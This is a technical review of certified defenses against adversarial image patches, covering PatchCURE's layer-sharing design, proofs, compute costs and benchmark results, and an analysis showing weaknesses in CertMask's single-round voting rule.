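Masking a group's features hides the same part of the picture as blanking its pixels would, because no other group's features depend on those pixels. However, sharing the early layers in this way means they cannot relate one group to another. For example, if a dog's head and tail lie in different groups, only the later layers can combine them.

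### BagNet, the convolutional version

For convolutional networks, PatchCURE uses BagNet, the architecture that Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard had already used. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters and some of its strides changed. A 1 by 1 filter doesn't combine neighbouring cells, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Each final feature is computed from a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on how many 3 by 3 filters remain. PatchCURE uses versions with squares 17, 33 and 45 pixels wide.

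BagNet is slower than ResNet-50 because it shrinks the feature map less, so its later layers process more cells. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50. The operation counts in the PatchCURE paper differ by a similar factor, 15.8 billion for BagNet-17 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. In that paper's timings, which used small batches and included data loading, BagNet was only about 1.5 times slower.

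BagNet also involves many more masks. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt 6 of BagNet-17's 26 features along each axis. PatchCURE's masks are just large enough to hide the corrupted block, and by default they move one feature at a time, which gives 21 positions per axis and 441 masks in all. Using this many masks is practical only if very little of the network runs after masking, and all the BagNet results in the paper use a split after the last convolutional layer.

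### Training with masked features

The later layers have to classify feature maps with large gaps in them, so Xiang and colleagues place random masks on the feature map at the split layer during training. They add double masking only after training, so the PatchCURE model they train is just a feedforward network and standard training methods work.

Like ViP, the transformer versions start from weights pretrained by masked autoencoding. Xiang and colleagues fine-tune these versions on ImageNet and train the BagNet versions from scratch.

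### From a patch to a set of masks

The formula for corrupted features, ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ per axis, gives the number of groups that a patch can touch. With 14x2 groups, the receptive fields are 32 pixels wide and start 32 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can therefore touch at most

⌈(32 + 32 − 1)/32⌉ = 2

of the seven groups. For example, a patch on pixels 40 to 71 touches the groups that cover pixels 32 to 63 and 64 to 95. A mask that hides two neighbouring groups has six possible positions, and these six masks cover every patch.

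Single columns are 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels apart, so the patch can touch ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 of the 14 groups, and the masks have 12 positions. With 2x2 groups, the patch can touch 2 of the 7 groups along each axis, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Most groups a 32-pixel patch touches | Masks (n) | Hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two masks | Distinct masked maps to certify |
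|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14x2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 29% | 57% | 21 |
| 14x1 | 14 | 3 | 12 | 21% | 43% | 78 |
| 2x2 | 49 | 4 | 36 | 8% | 16% | 666 |

The column groupings need few masks because each mask covers the full height of the image and only has to move sideways. Covering the full height also means that each mask hides much more of the image. With 14x2 groups, the worst pair of masks leaves the later layers only three of the seven strips from which to recognize an object.

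A defender can also reduce the number of masks by spacing them further apart and making them larger, as in PatchCleanser. With 14x1 groups, moving the mask two columns at a time requires masks four columns wide. The resulting six masks hide the same strips as the six masks for 14x2 groups.

### Why the certificate carries over

Let the network be split into an early part g and a later part h. The clean image x has the feature map f = g(x), and a patched version x′ has the map f′ = g(x′).

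The two maps can differ only in the groups that the patch touches, because every other group receives the same pixels in both images and no information from outside. The mask set contains a mask m\* that hides all the touched groups. Once it is on, the maps are identical:

f′ ⊙ m\* = f ⊙ m\*

Adding any second mask m keeps them identical, so the later part gives the same label for both:

h(f′ ⊙ m\* ⊙ m) = h(f ⊙ m\* ⊙ m)

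Xiang and colleagues' proof for PatchCleanser relies only on this fact about the patch, so it still holds when the feature map replaces the image and h replaces the classifier. If h gives the true label y on the clean feature map under every pair of masks, double masking returns y for every patched version of the image.

The same argument applies to BagNet, although its features have overlapping receptive fields instead of separate groups. The patch affects only the features whose receptive fields it touches. These features form a block, and the formula gives its maximum size, so one mask can hide it.

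The proof assumes the attacker can set the corrupted features to any values. A real patch can change them only through the early layers, so it may not be able to produce all of those values. The threat model for features is therefore at least as strong as the one for images, so the guarantee holds for real patches but may underestimate the defense's robustness.

In PatchCURE, two-mask correctness depends on the split layer and the grouping, because both change the network. PatchCURE may fail to certify an image that PatchCleanser certifies, and vice versa.

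### What the defense costs

The cost of classifying an image is the cost of the shared layers plus N times the cost of the later layers, where N is the average number of times the later layers run. If all the first-round labels agree, N equals the number of masks n. If the network has L layers that all cost the same, the total, measured in full forward passes, is

k/L + N × (L − k)/L

For ViT-B/16 with no second round, the model gives these costs:

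| Split layer (k) | 14x2, 6 masks | 14x1, 12 masks | 2x2, 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 9.25 | 27.25 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 9.75 |
| 11 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 3.92 |
| 12 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

With N masks, sharing a layer saves N − 1 runs of that layer. With six masks, sharing half of the layers reduces computation by only 42%, because the other half still runs six times. A defense must share nearly all of its layers to run almost as fast as an undefended network.

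The number of masks strongly affects computation at the middle splits. At k = 6, 2x2 groups require more than five times as much computation as 14x2 groups. At k = 12, the difference nearly disappears apart from the extra class tokens, so the defense can use many small masks with little added computation.

Sharing layers also limits how much an attacker can slow the system down. Even if an attack forces the defense to evaluate all 21 distinct masked maps for 14x2 groups, the defense needs the equivalent of only 0.75 + 21 × 0.25 = 6 forward passes at k = 9, provided it stores and reuses its results. PatchCleanser's worst case with 36 masks is 666 passes.

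Certifying an image takes the same 6 passes at k = 9, since it also requires all 21 maps. This reduces the computation needed for experiments as well as inference.

The saving is largest when there are several patches. Against two patches, 2x2 groups need 666 combinations of masks in the first round and up to 66,711 to certify an image. At k = 12 each combination takes about a million operations, so the first round adds roughly 3% to a forward pass, and certifying an image takes the equivalent of about three extra passes instead of tens of thousands. Xiang and colleagues certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches with this version.

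### Checking the model against the paper's operation counts

The paper lists operation counts for 14x2 groups at several split layers. Dividing each count by 17.6 billion, the count for one pass, and solving the compute formula for N gives the implied number of later-layer runs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts, and Xiang and colleagues do not report N.

| Split layer (k) | Operations per image (billions) | Equivalent full passes | Implied later-layer runs (N) |
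|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101.8 | 5.78 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 4.34 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 48.8 | 2.77 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 2.19 | 8.2 |
| 11 | 27.4 | 1.56 | 7.7 |

The equal-layer model fits well, since N stays between about 7 and 8 while the operation count falls by almost a factor of four. The first round accounts for six of these runs. Second rounds would naturally explain the rest, because each disagreeing mask adds at most six runs. The extra 1.4 to 2.2 runs per image, on average, would mean roughly one disagreeing mask for every three or four images. This is plausible because only the certified images, a little under half of the total, are sure to avoid a second round.

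The model fails when the masks come before the first layer. Six full passes of ViT-B take 105.6 billion operations, but the paper lists 92.0 billion for 14x2 groups at k = 0. The reason for the lower count is unclear. Token dropping could explain it, since each mask hides 56 tokens and a first-round pass without them would take 12.3 billion operations. The listed 92.0 billion would then cover six such passes and about two second-round passes. But the measured latency is 54.3 milliseconds at k = 0 and 44.1 at k = 3, a ratio of 1.23, which is close to what full-size passes would give.

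### Masking before the first layer and after the last

At k = 0 nothing is shared and the network has no local attention, so PatchCURE is the same algorithm as PatchCleanser. The grouping then determines only the shape of the masks. Groups of 2x2 give the 36 squares aligned with the token grid that were described earlier, and groups of 14x2 give six vertical bands, each 64 pixels wide.

At k = 12, all the attention layers are local. Only average pooling, which combines the visible tokens into one vector, and a linear classifier run after masking. The classifier multiplies 768 numbers by the weights for 1,000 classes, which takes 0.77 million multiplications, or about 1/23,000 of a forward pass. Running it six or even 36 times makes no visible difference to the total. In the paper, the operation count for 14x2 groups is 17.6 billion both with and without the defense.

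BagNet's 441 masks add some computation. BagNet-17 has 2,048 features at each location, so one run of its linear classifier takes about 2 million multiplications and 441 runs take 0.9 billion. The published count rises from 15.8 to 17.1 billion, and pooling and second rounds probably account for the rest of the increase. Certification has to check 97,461 distinct masked maps per image, which takes about 200 billion multiplications, or roughly 13 forward passes of BagNet-17.

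In this extreme case PatchCURE resembles PatchGuard, except that it applies double masking to the final feature map instead of deleting the highest-scoring windows.

When every layer is local, the network cannot analyze how distant parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that, for BagNet, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Column groups reduce this problem because attention can still relate everything within a full-height strip. Moving the split even one layer earlier restores global attention in that layer, but the layer then has to run for every mask.

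### Patch size, patch shape and retraining

Like double masking, PatchCURE needs an upper estimate of the patch's size and shape. The code published by Xiang and colleagues takes the patch width as a setting and derives the masks from it. Changing the estimate does not require retraining, but larger patches quickly become a problem for the column groupings.

With 14x2 groups, a patch up to 65 pixels wide touches at most three of the seven groups, so two masks leave at least one group visible. A patch 66 pixels wide can touch four groups, so the masks must be four groups wide, and the first and last together hide the entire feature map. The later layers give every empty map the same label, so only images of that class could be certified. Two masks always leave part of the image visible for patches up to 81 pixels wide with 14x1 groups and up to 161 pixels wide with 2x2 groups.

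Column-group masks hide the full height of the image, so the certificate for a 32-pixel square also covers a patch 32 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. But like voting on vertical strips, column groups fail against wide, flat patches. A defender who expects such patches would need horizontal groups or 2x2 groups.

The other practical limit is that PatchCURE requires retraining, whereas PatchCleanser can use an existing classifier as it is. PatchCURE changes how the early layers exchange information, so weights learned with global attention no longer suit them. The split layer and the grouping are also part of the network's design, so moving from k = 9 to k = 6, for instance, means fine-tuning another model. An operator therefore cannot adjust the split on a running system when more computing power becomes available.

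## 2024: the measured trade-off between throughput, clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues trained a family of PatchCURE models, because every split layer and grouping needs its own trained network, and compared them with eight earlier recovery defenses. The fastest PatchCURE model classifies 190 ImageNet images per second, almost as many as an undefended ViT-B/16, with 78.3% clean and 44.2% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser reaches 61.1% certified accuracy but classifies only 2.1 images per second. The difference in certified accuracy comes mostly from the size of the masked regions and much less from the number of layers that run after masking.

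### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

The figures below are for one 32 by 32 pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image. Xiang and colleagues timed the defenses on one RTX A4000 in batches of four clean images. The labels 14x2, 14x1 and 2x2 give the size of the token groups, and k is how many of the 12 layers run only once.

| Defense | Masks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
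|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 12 | 6 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE 14x1, k = 12 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE 2x2, k = 12 | 36 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 11 | 6 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 9 | 6 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 6 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 0 | 6 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
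| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 9 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE 14x1, k = 0 | 12 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCleanser, default | 36 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE 2x2, k = 0 | 36 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The number of masks for the faster PatchCleanser setting, nine, is inferred from its 216 billion operations per image. That is about 12 passes of ViT-B, which is consistent with nine masks and an occasional second round. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is slightly below the 62.1% reported in 2021 because the earlier network was trained on additional images.

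The other defenses gave these results:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed ViT, faster setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| ViP, faster setting | 75.3% | 38.3% | 7.7 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
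| Smoothed ViT, stronger setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP, stronger setting | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |

No code was available for BagCert, ECViT and ViP, so Xiang and colleagues copied the accuracies from the original papers and timed their own re-implementations. Small differences in speed mean little, because a second table in the PatchCURE paper gives PatchGuard 162.9 images per second instead of 177.4, and BagCert and Clipped BagNet are also about 10% slower there.

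PatchCURE's fastest model runs at about PatchGuard's speed, but its clean accuracy is 24 points higher and its certified accuracy 18 points higher. To see where the gains come from, Xiang and colleagues also ran PatchGuard's procedure on PatchCURE's networks. With 14x2 groups, PatchGuard reached 76.9% clean accuracy but only 23.1% certified accuracy, slightly less than with BagNet. Nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from the transformer and its training, while the gain in certified accuracy comes from double masking.

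BagNet versions of PatchCURE were slower and less accurate. The best of them reached 44.1% certified accuracy and 65.4% clean accuracy at 115.1 images per second. The 14x2 model with k = 12 was better on all three measures.

### Moving the split

With 14x2 groups, moving the split from after the last layer to before the first raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points and certified accuracy by 3.6. This closes nearly all of the 4.2-point gap to PatchCleanser in clean accuracy, but only about a fifth of the 17-point gap in certified accuracy. Certified accuracy stays between 44.2% and 47.8% no matter how much speed an operator gives up by moving the split.

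Going from k = 12 to k = 11 restores global attention in a single layer. This step adds the most certified accuracy, 1.7 of the total 3.6 points, but cuts throughput by 43%. Restoring the last three layers makes almost no difference to accuracy, since k = 3 already reaches 82.1% clean and 47.8% certified accuracy, at 23.9 images per second.

Dividing one second by the throughput gives 5.3 milliseconds per image at k = 12 and 9.2 at k = 11. Each further layer that runs after masking adds about 4 milliseconds, down to k = 3, while each layer of an undefended ViT-B takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

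At k = 12, most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from local attention. Without any defense, the 14x2 network scores 79.4%, compared with 83.7% for ViT-B. Double masking lowers the 14x2 network's score by a further 1.1 points.

### Using smaller masks

The three versions with k = 0 show the effect of the masks alone, because they all use global attention throughout. Their clean accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other. Certified accuracy rises from 47.8% to 53.8% and then 61.6% as each mask hides less of the image (29%, 21% and then 8%). The number of masks rises from 6 to 12 and then 36, so throughput falls from 19.7 to 2.0 images per second.

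At k = 12, smaller masks barely reduce speed but no longer bring such gains, because smaller groups also shrink the receptive fields of all the features. With 2x2 groups, the undefended network's accuracy is only 72.7%. PatchCURE then certifies 66% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 62% for 14x1 groups and 56% for 14x2, but it classifies fewer images correctly. Certified accuracy therefore peaks at 47.1% with 14x1 groups.

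Xiang and colleagues also tried fewer, larger masks with 14x1 groups and k = 3. This increased throughput and lowered both clean and certified accuracy, as it does in PatchCleanser.

### Is PatchCURE the best at every speed?

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A non-dominated point is a defense that no other defense in the comparison dominates. There is no reason to choose a dominated defense, but choosing among non-dominated points means trading one measure against another.

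Across throughput, clean accuracy and certified accuracy, PatchCURE dominates every earlier defense except PatchCleanser. The 14x2 model with k = 12 alone dominates all of these defenses except ECViT, whose clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher. The model with k = 11 dominates ECViT.

Xiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that PatchCURE has the best robustness and clean accuracy at every level of efficiency. This holds only if PatchCleanser counts as a version of PatchCURE. It can be counted as one because PatchCURE with k = 0 is the same algorithm, but an operator who chooses that version saves no computation by sharing layers.

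The faster PatchCleanser setting beats the 14x1 model with k = 0 on both speed (12.5 against 8.3 images per second) and certified accuracy (55.1% against 53.8%). The 14x1 model's only advantage is half a point of clean accuracy, which keeps it from being dominated. Nine square masks work better here than 12 vertical bands because they fit a square patch more closely. Each square hides 18% of the image and two hide at most 37%, compared with 21% and 43% for the bands.

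Few of the intermediate splits are useful if only speed and certified accuracy matter. The 14x1 model with k = 12 is faster than the 14x2 models with k = 11, 10 and 9 and certifies more images. The 14x2 model with k = 6 has a certified accuracy 0.4 points higher than the 14x1 model's, but runs at less than a fifth of the speed. The intermediate splits are worthwhile mainly for their clean accuracy, which is 3 to 6 points higher than the 14x1 model's.

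None of the 14x2 models reaches 50% certified accuracy. Combining smaller masks with an intermediate split can reach it while still sharing layers. Zhou and colleagues trained such a model for the MRCert study in 2026, using the published PatchCURE code with 14x1 groups and k = 6. It reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy, close to the 82.5% and 53.8% of the version with k = 0.

PatchCURE does not report the throughput of 14x1 groups with k = 6. Raising k from 0 to 6 made the defense 1.75 times as fast with 14x2 groups, so 14x1 groups with k = 6 should process about 14 or 15 images per second on an A4000. That would be slightly faster than PatchCleanser with nine masks, but clean and certified accuracy are both slightly lower. At this level of robustness, sharing half the layers seems to have no clear advantage over using fewer masks on an ordinary network. PatchCURE has a clear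 advantage at higher speeds, where PatchCleanser would need so few masks that each would hide a large part of the image.

### Latency and memory

Latency matters more than throughput when images arrive one at a time. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. The 14x2 model with k = 6 takes 32.4 milliseconds on average, which barely fits. It takes 21.1 milliseconds with k = 9 and 10.3 with k = 12. PatchCleanser takes 82.7 milliseconds with its faster setting and 460.6 with 36 masks.

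The fastest PatchCURE model has almost the same throughput as ViT-B but 37% higher latency (10.3 milliseconds compared with 7.5). Rearranging the tokens into groups and running the final masking step add overhead, which has a larger effect when the GPU processes only one image. Two defenses can also rank differently on throughput and latency. The faster Smoothed ViT setting has slightly higher throughput than the 14x2 model with k = 0 (20.5 images per second compared with 19.7), but its latency is more than three times as high (177.3 milliseconds compared with 54.3).

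Memory use depends partly on whether the code processes the masked copies together.

| Model | Peak GPU memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 361 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 12 | 362 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 0 to 11 | 512 to 518 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 647 |
| PatchCURE 14x1, k = 0 | 765 |
| PatchCURE 2x2, k = 0 | 2,182 |
| PatchCleanser, default | 2,303 |

Xiang and colleagues used a specially optimized implementation for k = 12, which explains part of the jump between k = 12 and k = 11. These amounts are all small for a workstation card like the A4000, but they could matter on the embedded hardware in a vehicle or camera, which the paper leaves to future work.

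### Larger patches and two patches

The groupings differ much more in certified accuracy when the patch is larger. Xiang and colleagues tested patches up to 192 pixels wide and found that the 14x2 model with k = 12 lost certified accuracy fastest. The 2x2 version lost it more slowly, and PatchCleanser did best. The mask sizes explain this order. For a 64-pixel patch, two masks can hide 86% of the image with 14x2 groups and 71% with 14x1 groups, but only 37% with 2x2 groups. A defender who is unsure of the patch size therefore has reason to prefer small square groups, even though the standard 32-pixel test favours columns.

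Smaller patches help for the same reason. Each mask covers two columns of tokens for a 16-pixel patch, instead of three for a 32-pixel one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the 14x1 model with k = 6 certified 63.5% of ImageNet images against the 16-pixel patch, 10 points more than against the 32-pixel one.

With two patches, the 2x2 model with k = 12 has higher certified accuracy than the 14x1 model with k = 6, even at 32 pixels. The 2x2 model had 34.9% certified accuracy and 72.0% clean accuracy, and ran at 164.6 images per second. Zhou and colleagues' experiments imply only 15.6% certified accuracy for the 14x1 model, because their strictest certificate has the same four-mask condition as a PatchCURE certificate for two patches. Against one patch, the 14x1 model had the higher certified accuracy, 53.4% to 46.8%. But four of its masks can hide 12 of the 14 columns, or 86% of the image,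 while four masks with 2x2 groups hide at most a third.

With 14x1 groups and two patches at least 48 pixels wide, four masks can cover everything, and Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE then certifies no images. They also state that the 2x2 version cannot handle two patches, but the 34.9% figure contradicts this.

### Other datasets and a larger network

PatchCURE's lead over the strip-voting defenses is less clear on CIFAR-10, whose images Xiang and colleagues enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The patch again covers 2% of the image.

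| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 12 | 95.3% | 67.6% | 190.0 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 6 | 96.8% | 70.3% | 44.4 |
| PatchCURE 2x2, k = 3 | 97.8% | 80.5% | 5.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 98.0% | 86.5% | 3.8 |
| ECViT | 93.5% | 76.4% | 2.3 |
| Smoothed ViT | 90.8% | 67.6% | 0.7 |

Here ECViT's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than that of the fastest PatchCURE model, whereas on ImageNet it was 2.5 points lower. PatchCURE needs smaller masks to exceed ECViT's certified accuracy, and the 2x2 version in the table is still twice as fast as ECViT.

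The 14x1 model with k = 6 again looks like a good compromise. Zhou and colleagues measured 98.2% clean and 80.9% certified accuracy for it on CIFAR-10. Both are slightly higher than for the 2x2 model with k = 3, but the differences may not be meaningful because the two groups trained their networks separately. A first round takes the equivalent of 6.5 full passes, compared with 27 for the 2x2 model.

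The 14x2 model with k = 6 did worse on two harder datasets. Its certified accuracy was 40.2% on CIFAR-100 and 33.8% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Its clean accuracy on SVHN was 95.7%, so it classifies the digits well when nothing is hidden. As with traffic signs, the certified accuracy is probably low because two vertical bands can easily cover the digit.

Using a larger network is an alternative to moving the split. Xiang and colleagues tested ViT-L with all 24 of its layers shared. It reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. ViT-B with k = 9 runs at 58.4 images per second, with 80.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracy reported as 46.2% in one table and 46.7% in another.

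Xiang and colleagues present this as a point in favour of adjusting the split, because the smaller network needs 516 megabytes of memory and the larger one needs 1,203 megabytes. But if memory is plentiful, ViT-L is slightly better. Its speed also hardly depends on how often the masks disagree, because only a small classifier runs after masking.

### Detection

PatchCURE certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images per second with the single-round procedure that only raises an alert, using 14x2 groups and k = 12. Minority Reports with an ordinary ViT certified 74.3% and ViP's detection method certified 74.6%, both at 2.5 images per second. PatchCURE is almost 80 times as fast, but its certified accuracy is about 10 points lower. For recovery, the fastest PatchCURE model is 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser, with certified accuracy 17 points lower.

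The best grouping also changes for detection, where certified accuracy is 64.7% with 14x2 groups, 63.5% with 14x1 and 59.5% with 2x2. Detection applies only one mask at a time, so the large 14x2 masks leave at least 71% of the image visible, and the wider view of each feature matters more.

As with ViP, these figures are also the clean accuracies. The best is about 15 points below the same network's clean accuracy without a defense. Most of the gap must be false alarms, which would be too many for a system that hands control to a person at every alert.

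### Speed on clean images and under attack

All the throughputs above are for clean images. Attacks that trigger second rounds slow down PatchCleanser and every version of PatchCURE except those with k = 12.

Second rounds take up much of PatchCleanser's time on clean ImageNet images. Its 1,205 billion operations per image equal about 68 passes of ViT-B, 32 more than the first round needs. The 2021 timings had suggested about 40 passes in total, but with a different network and different code. On CIFAR-10, where the masks rarely change the prediction, PatchCleanser classifies 3.8 images per second, compared with 2.1 on ImageNet. The undefended network runs at nearly the same speed on both datasets. If time is proportional to the number of passes, PatchCleanser needs about 38 passes per image on CIFAR-10, barely more than one round.

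The next table estimates how many full forward passes the defense needs under attack. The clean averages come from the published operation counts, and the other columns use the formula for shared layers given earlier. As before, a typical attack leaves one disagreeing mask. In the worst case, every mask gives a different label and the defense reuses no results.

| Defense | Clean average | Typical attack | Worst case |
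|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 12 | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 11 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| PatchCURE 14x2, k = 6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| PatchCleanser, 9 masks | 12 | 18 | 81 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 68 | 72 | 1,296 |

An ordinary attack therefore slows these defenses only modestly. It increases the computation for PatchCURE with k = 6 by half, which would reduce throughput from 34 to about 23 images per second and push latency beyond the 33 milliseconds available per video frame. It has little effect on the average computation for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

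In the worst case, PatchCleanser would need about 9 seconds for one image, while PatchCURE with k = 6 would process about eight images per second. These are upper limits on running time, since an attacker may be unable to produce a different label under every mask, but designers of a system with a fixed deadline should still plan for them.

### Later checks of the results

Xiang and colleagues published their code and trained weights. In their artifact appendix from August 2024, they explain how to repeat the main experiments and expect differences below 1% on other hardware, because the algorithms involve no randomness. Repeating the main table takes about four days on one A4000. A single command, presumably the one for 2x2 groups with k = 0, takes three of those days.

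The appendix also lists the expected results of a quick test of the fastest model on 100 images, which are 82% clean accuracy and 53% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy is almost 9 points higher than the result for all 50,000 images, so samples this small are useful for checking an installation but not for comparing defenses.

Zhou and colleagues partially replicated PatchCURE using a 14x1 model with k = 6. The main PatchCURE table does not include this version, but its accuracies lie between those for k = 12 and k = 0, as expected. They also attacked the model on 500 ImageNet images, optimizing each patch from 80 random starting points with 150 steps each. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network classified none of the images correctly, and PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly. The attack targeted the network without its defense, so a stronger attack could lower this accuracy,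 though the certificate guarantees about 53% against any attack.

Researchers have examined the speeds less than the accuracies. Zhou and colleagues report how many hours certification takes but not how many images per second the defense classifies. *CertMask* compares its accuracy with that of PatchCleanser and older defenses, but it leaves out PatchCURE and gives no running times. Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser with all 36 masks in 2026 and measured only accuracy. The throughput comparison therefore still relies on measurements that PatchCURE's own developers made on one type of graphics card.

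## 2025 to 2026: can a single round of masks give the same guarantee?

CertMask, presented at AAAI 2026, replaces double masking's two rounds with one. It covers every possible patch with several masks and chooses a label by counting votes. CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. However, the published voting rule does not guarantee recovery, and the 75.5% probably measures detection. The single round also seems to need more forward passes than double masking. MRCert, from October 2026, applies up to four masks at once to certify images during use, so combinations of masks add to the computation at inference.

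### Covering every patch several times

A mask hides a patch completely if the patch's center lies at least half a patch width inside the mask's edges. For a mask m pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, these centers form a square m − p pixels wide. *CertMask* lays these squares side by side until they cover the image. If the image is L pixels wide, this takes ⌈L/(m − p)⌉² masks, and at least one of them hides any given patch.

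The coverage number c is the number of masks that must hide each patch. Each mask takes care of an area of (m − p)², and the whole image needs covering c times, which leads to the published lower bound on the number of masks N:

N ≥ c⌈L²/(m − p)²⌉

The developers propose two ways to reach a coverage of c:

- Replicated tiling repeats the same grid of masks c times. It uses c⌈L/(m − p)⌉² masks.
- Offset tiling splits c into two factors, a and b, and places the masks closer together, (m − p)/a pixels apart horizontally and (m − p)/b vertically. It uses ⌈aL/(m − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(m − p)⌉ masks. A mask that runs over the edge of the image continues on the opposite side.

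The lower bound is slightly too high because it rounds up before multiplying by c, while the area argument only justifies rounding up afterwards. For an image one and a half allowed squares wide and one high, with c = 2, the bound requires four masks, but offset tiling needs only three.

A larger gap is that none of the paper's four theorems shows that the defense returns the right label once the patch is hidden. The theorems are about geometry and show only that enough masks hide the patch, which is the covering property that PatchCleanser also needs.

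### The voting rule and the published results

The rule appears in the caption of *CertMask*'s overview figure. The classifier labels every masked copy once, and the defense then decides as follows:

1. If all the labels agree, return the shared label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly c times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the majority label.

The idea is that an attack changes every prediction except those under the c masks that hide the patch, so the true label should appear exactly c times.

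The main experiments use offset tiling with c = 3 × 2 = 6. The networks have the same architectures and Cutout training as PatchCleanser's.

| Dataset and network | Patch | CertMask clean | CertMask certified | PatchCleanser clean | PatchCleanser certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
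| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 3% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 2% | 81.7% | 69.8% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 2.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The developers attribute much of the gain to fixed masks, which they contrast with "randomized masking" in PatchCleanser. But PatchCleanser's double masking is deterministic and also uses a fixed set of masks.

### How an attacker can defeat the rule

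As explained for double masking, the labels predicted under single masks are not always enough to determine the true label if no mask hides both of two possible patch positions. Hiding each patch six times doesn't change this, since a 48-pixel mask cannot hide patches in opposite corners of the image at once.

The voting rule fails in simple ways. The formula for offset tiling gives 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. The table shows three possible votes, assuming that six masks hide the patch and the attacker controls the other 1,170 predictions.

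| What the attacker does | Votes for the true label | Votes for a false label | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes all 1,170 predictions | 6 | 1,170 | True |
| Leaves one of them correct | 7 | 1,169 | False |
| Changes only six of them | 1,170 | 6 | False |

In the second row, no label appears exactly six times, so the false majority wins. In the third row, the false label wins because it appears exactly six times, even though nearly all the predictions are correct.

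The attacker may get the extra correct vote without any effort. Besides the six masks that hide the patch, about ten neighbouring masks leave only a strip of it visible, at most about 8 pixels wide. The classifier may well predict the true label under some of these masks, and the defense would then return the false majority. The *CertMask* experiments include no simulated attacks, which might have revealed this failure.

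The geometry does not ensure an exact count either. The paper's theorems are about at least c masks hiding the patch, but the rule needs exactly c. With c = 1 and the same mask and patch sizes, the masks start 16 pixels apart and each hides patches at 17 starting positions along an axis. Neighbouring masks therefore both hide one of these positions, and about 13% of patch positions are hidden at least twice. An attacker who places the patch at one of these positions and changes the predictions from all the masks that don't hide it makes the defense return the false label.

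Changing "exactly c" to "at least c" would not repair the rule, because the false label usually appears at least c times too.

Replicated tiling has no benefit over single coverage. The classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same masked image, so repeating each mask six times only multiplies every vote count by six. In the published results for ViT on ImageNet with a 3% patch, replicated tiling with c = 6 and single coverage both have 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy.

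### What the 75.5% probably measures

*CertMask* defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a certification procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes this procedure. It most likely checks whether the classifier is right with each mask applied alone to the clean image, a condition that is enough for detection but not for recovery.

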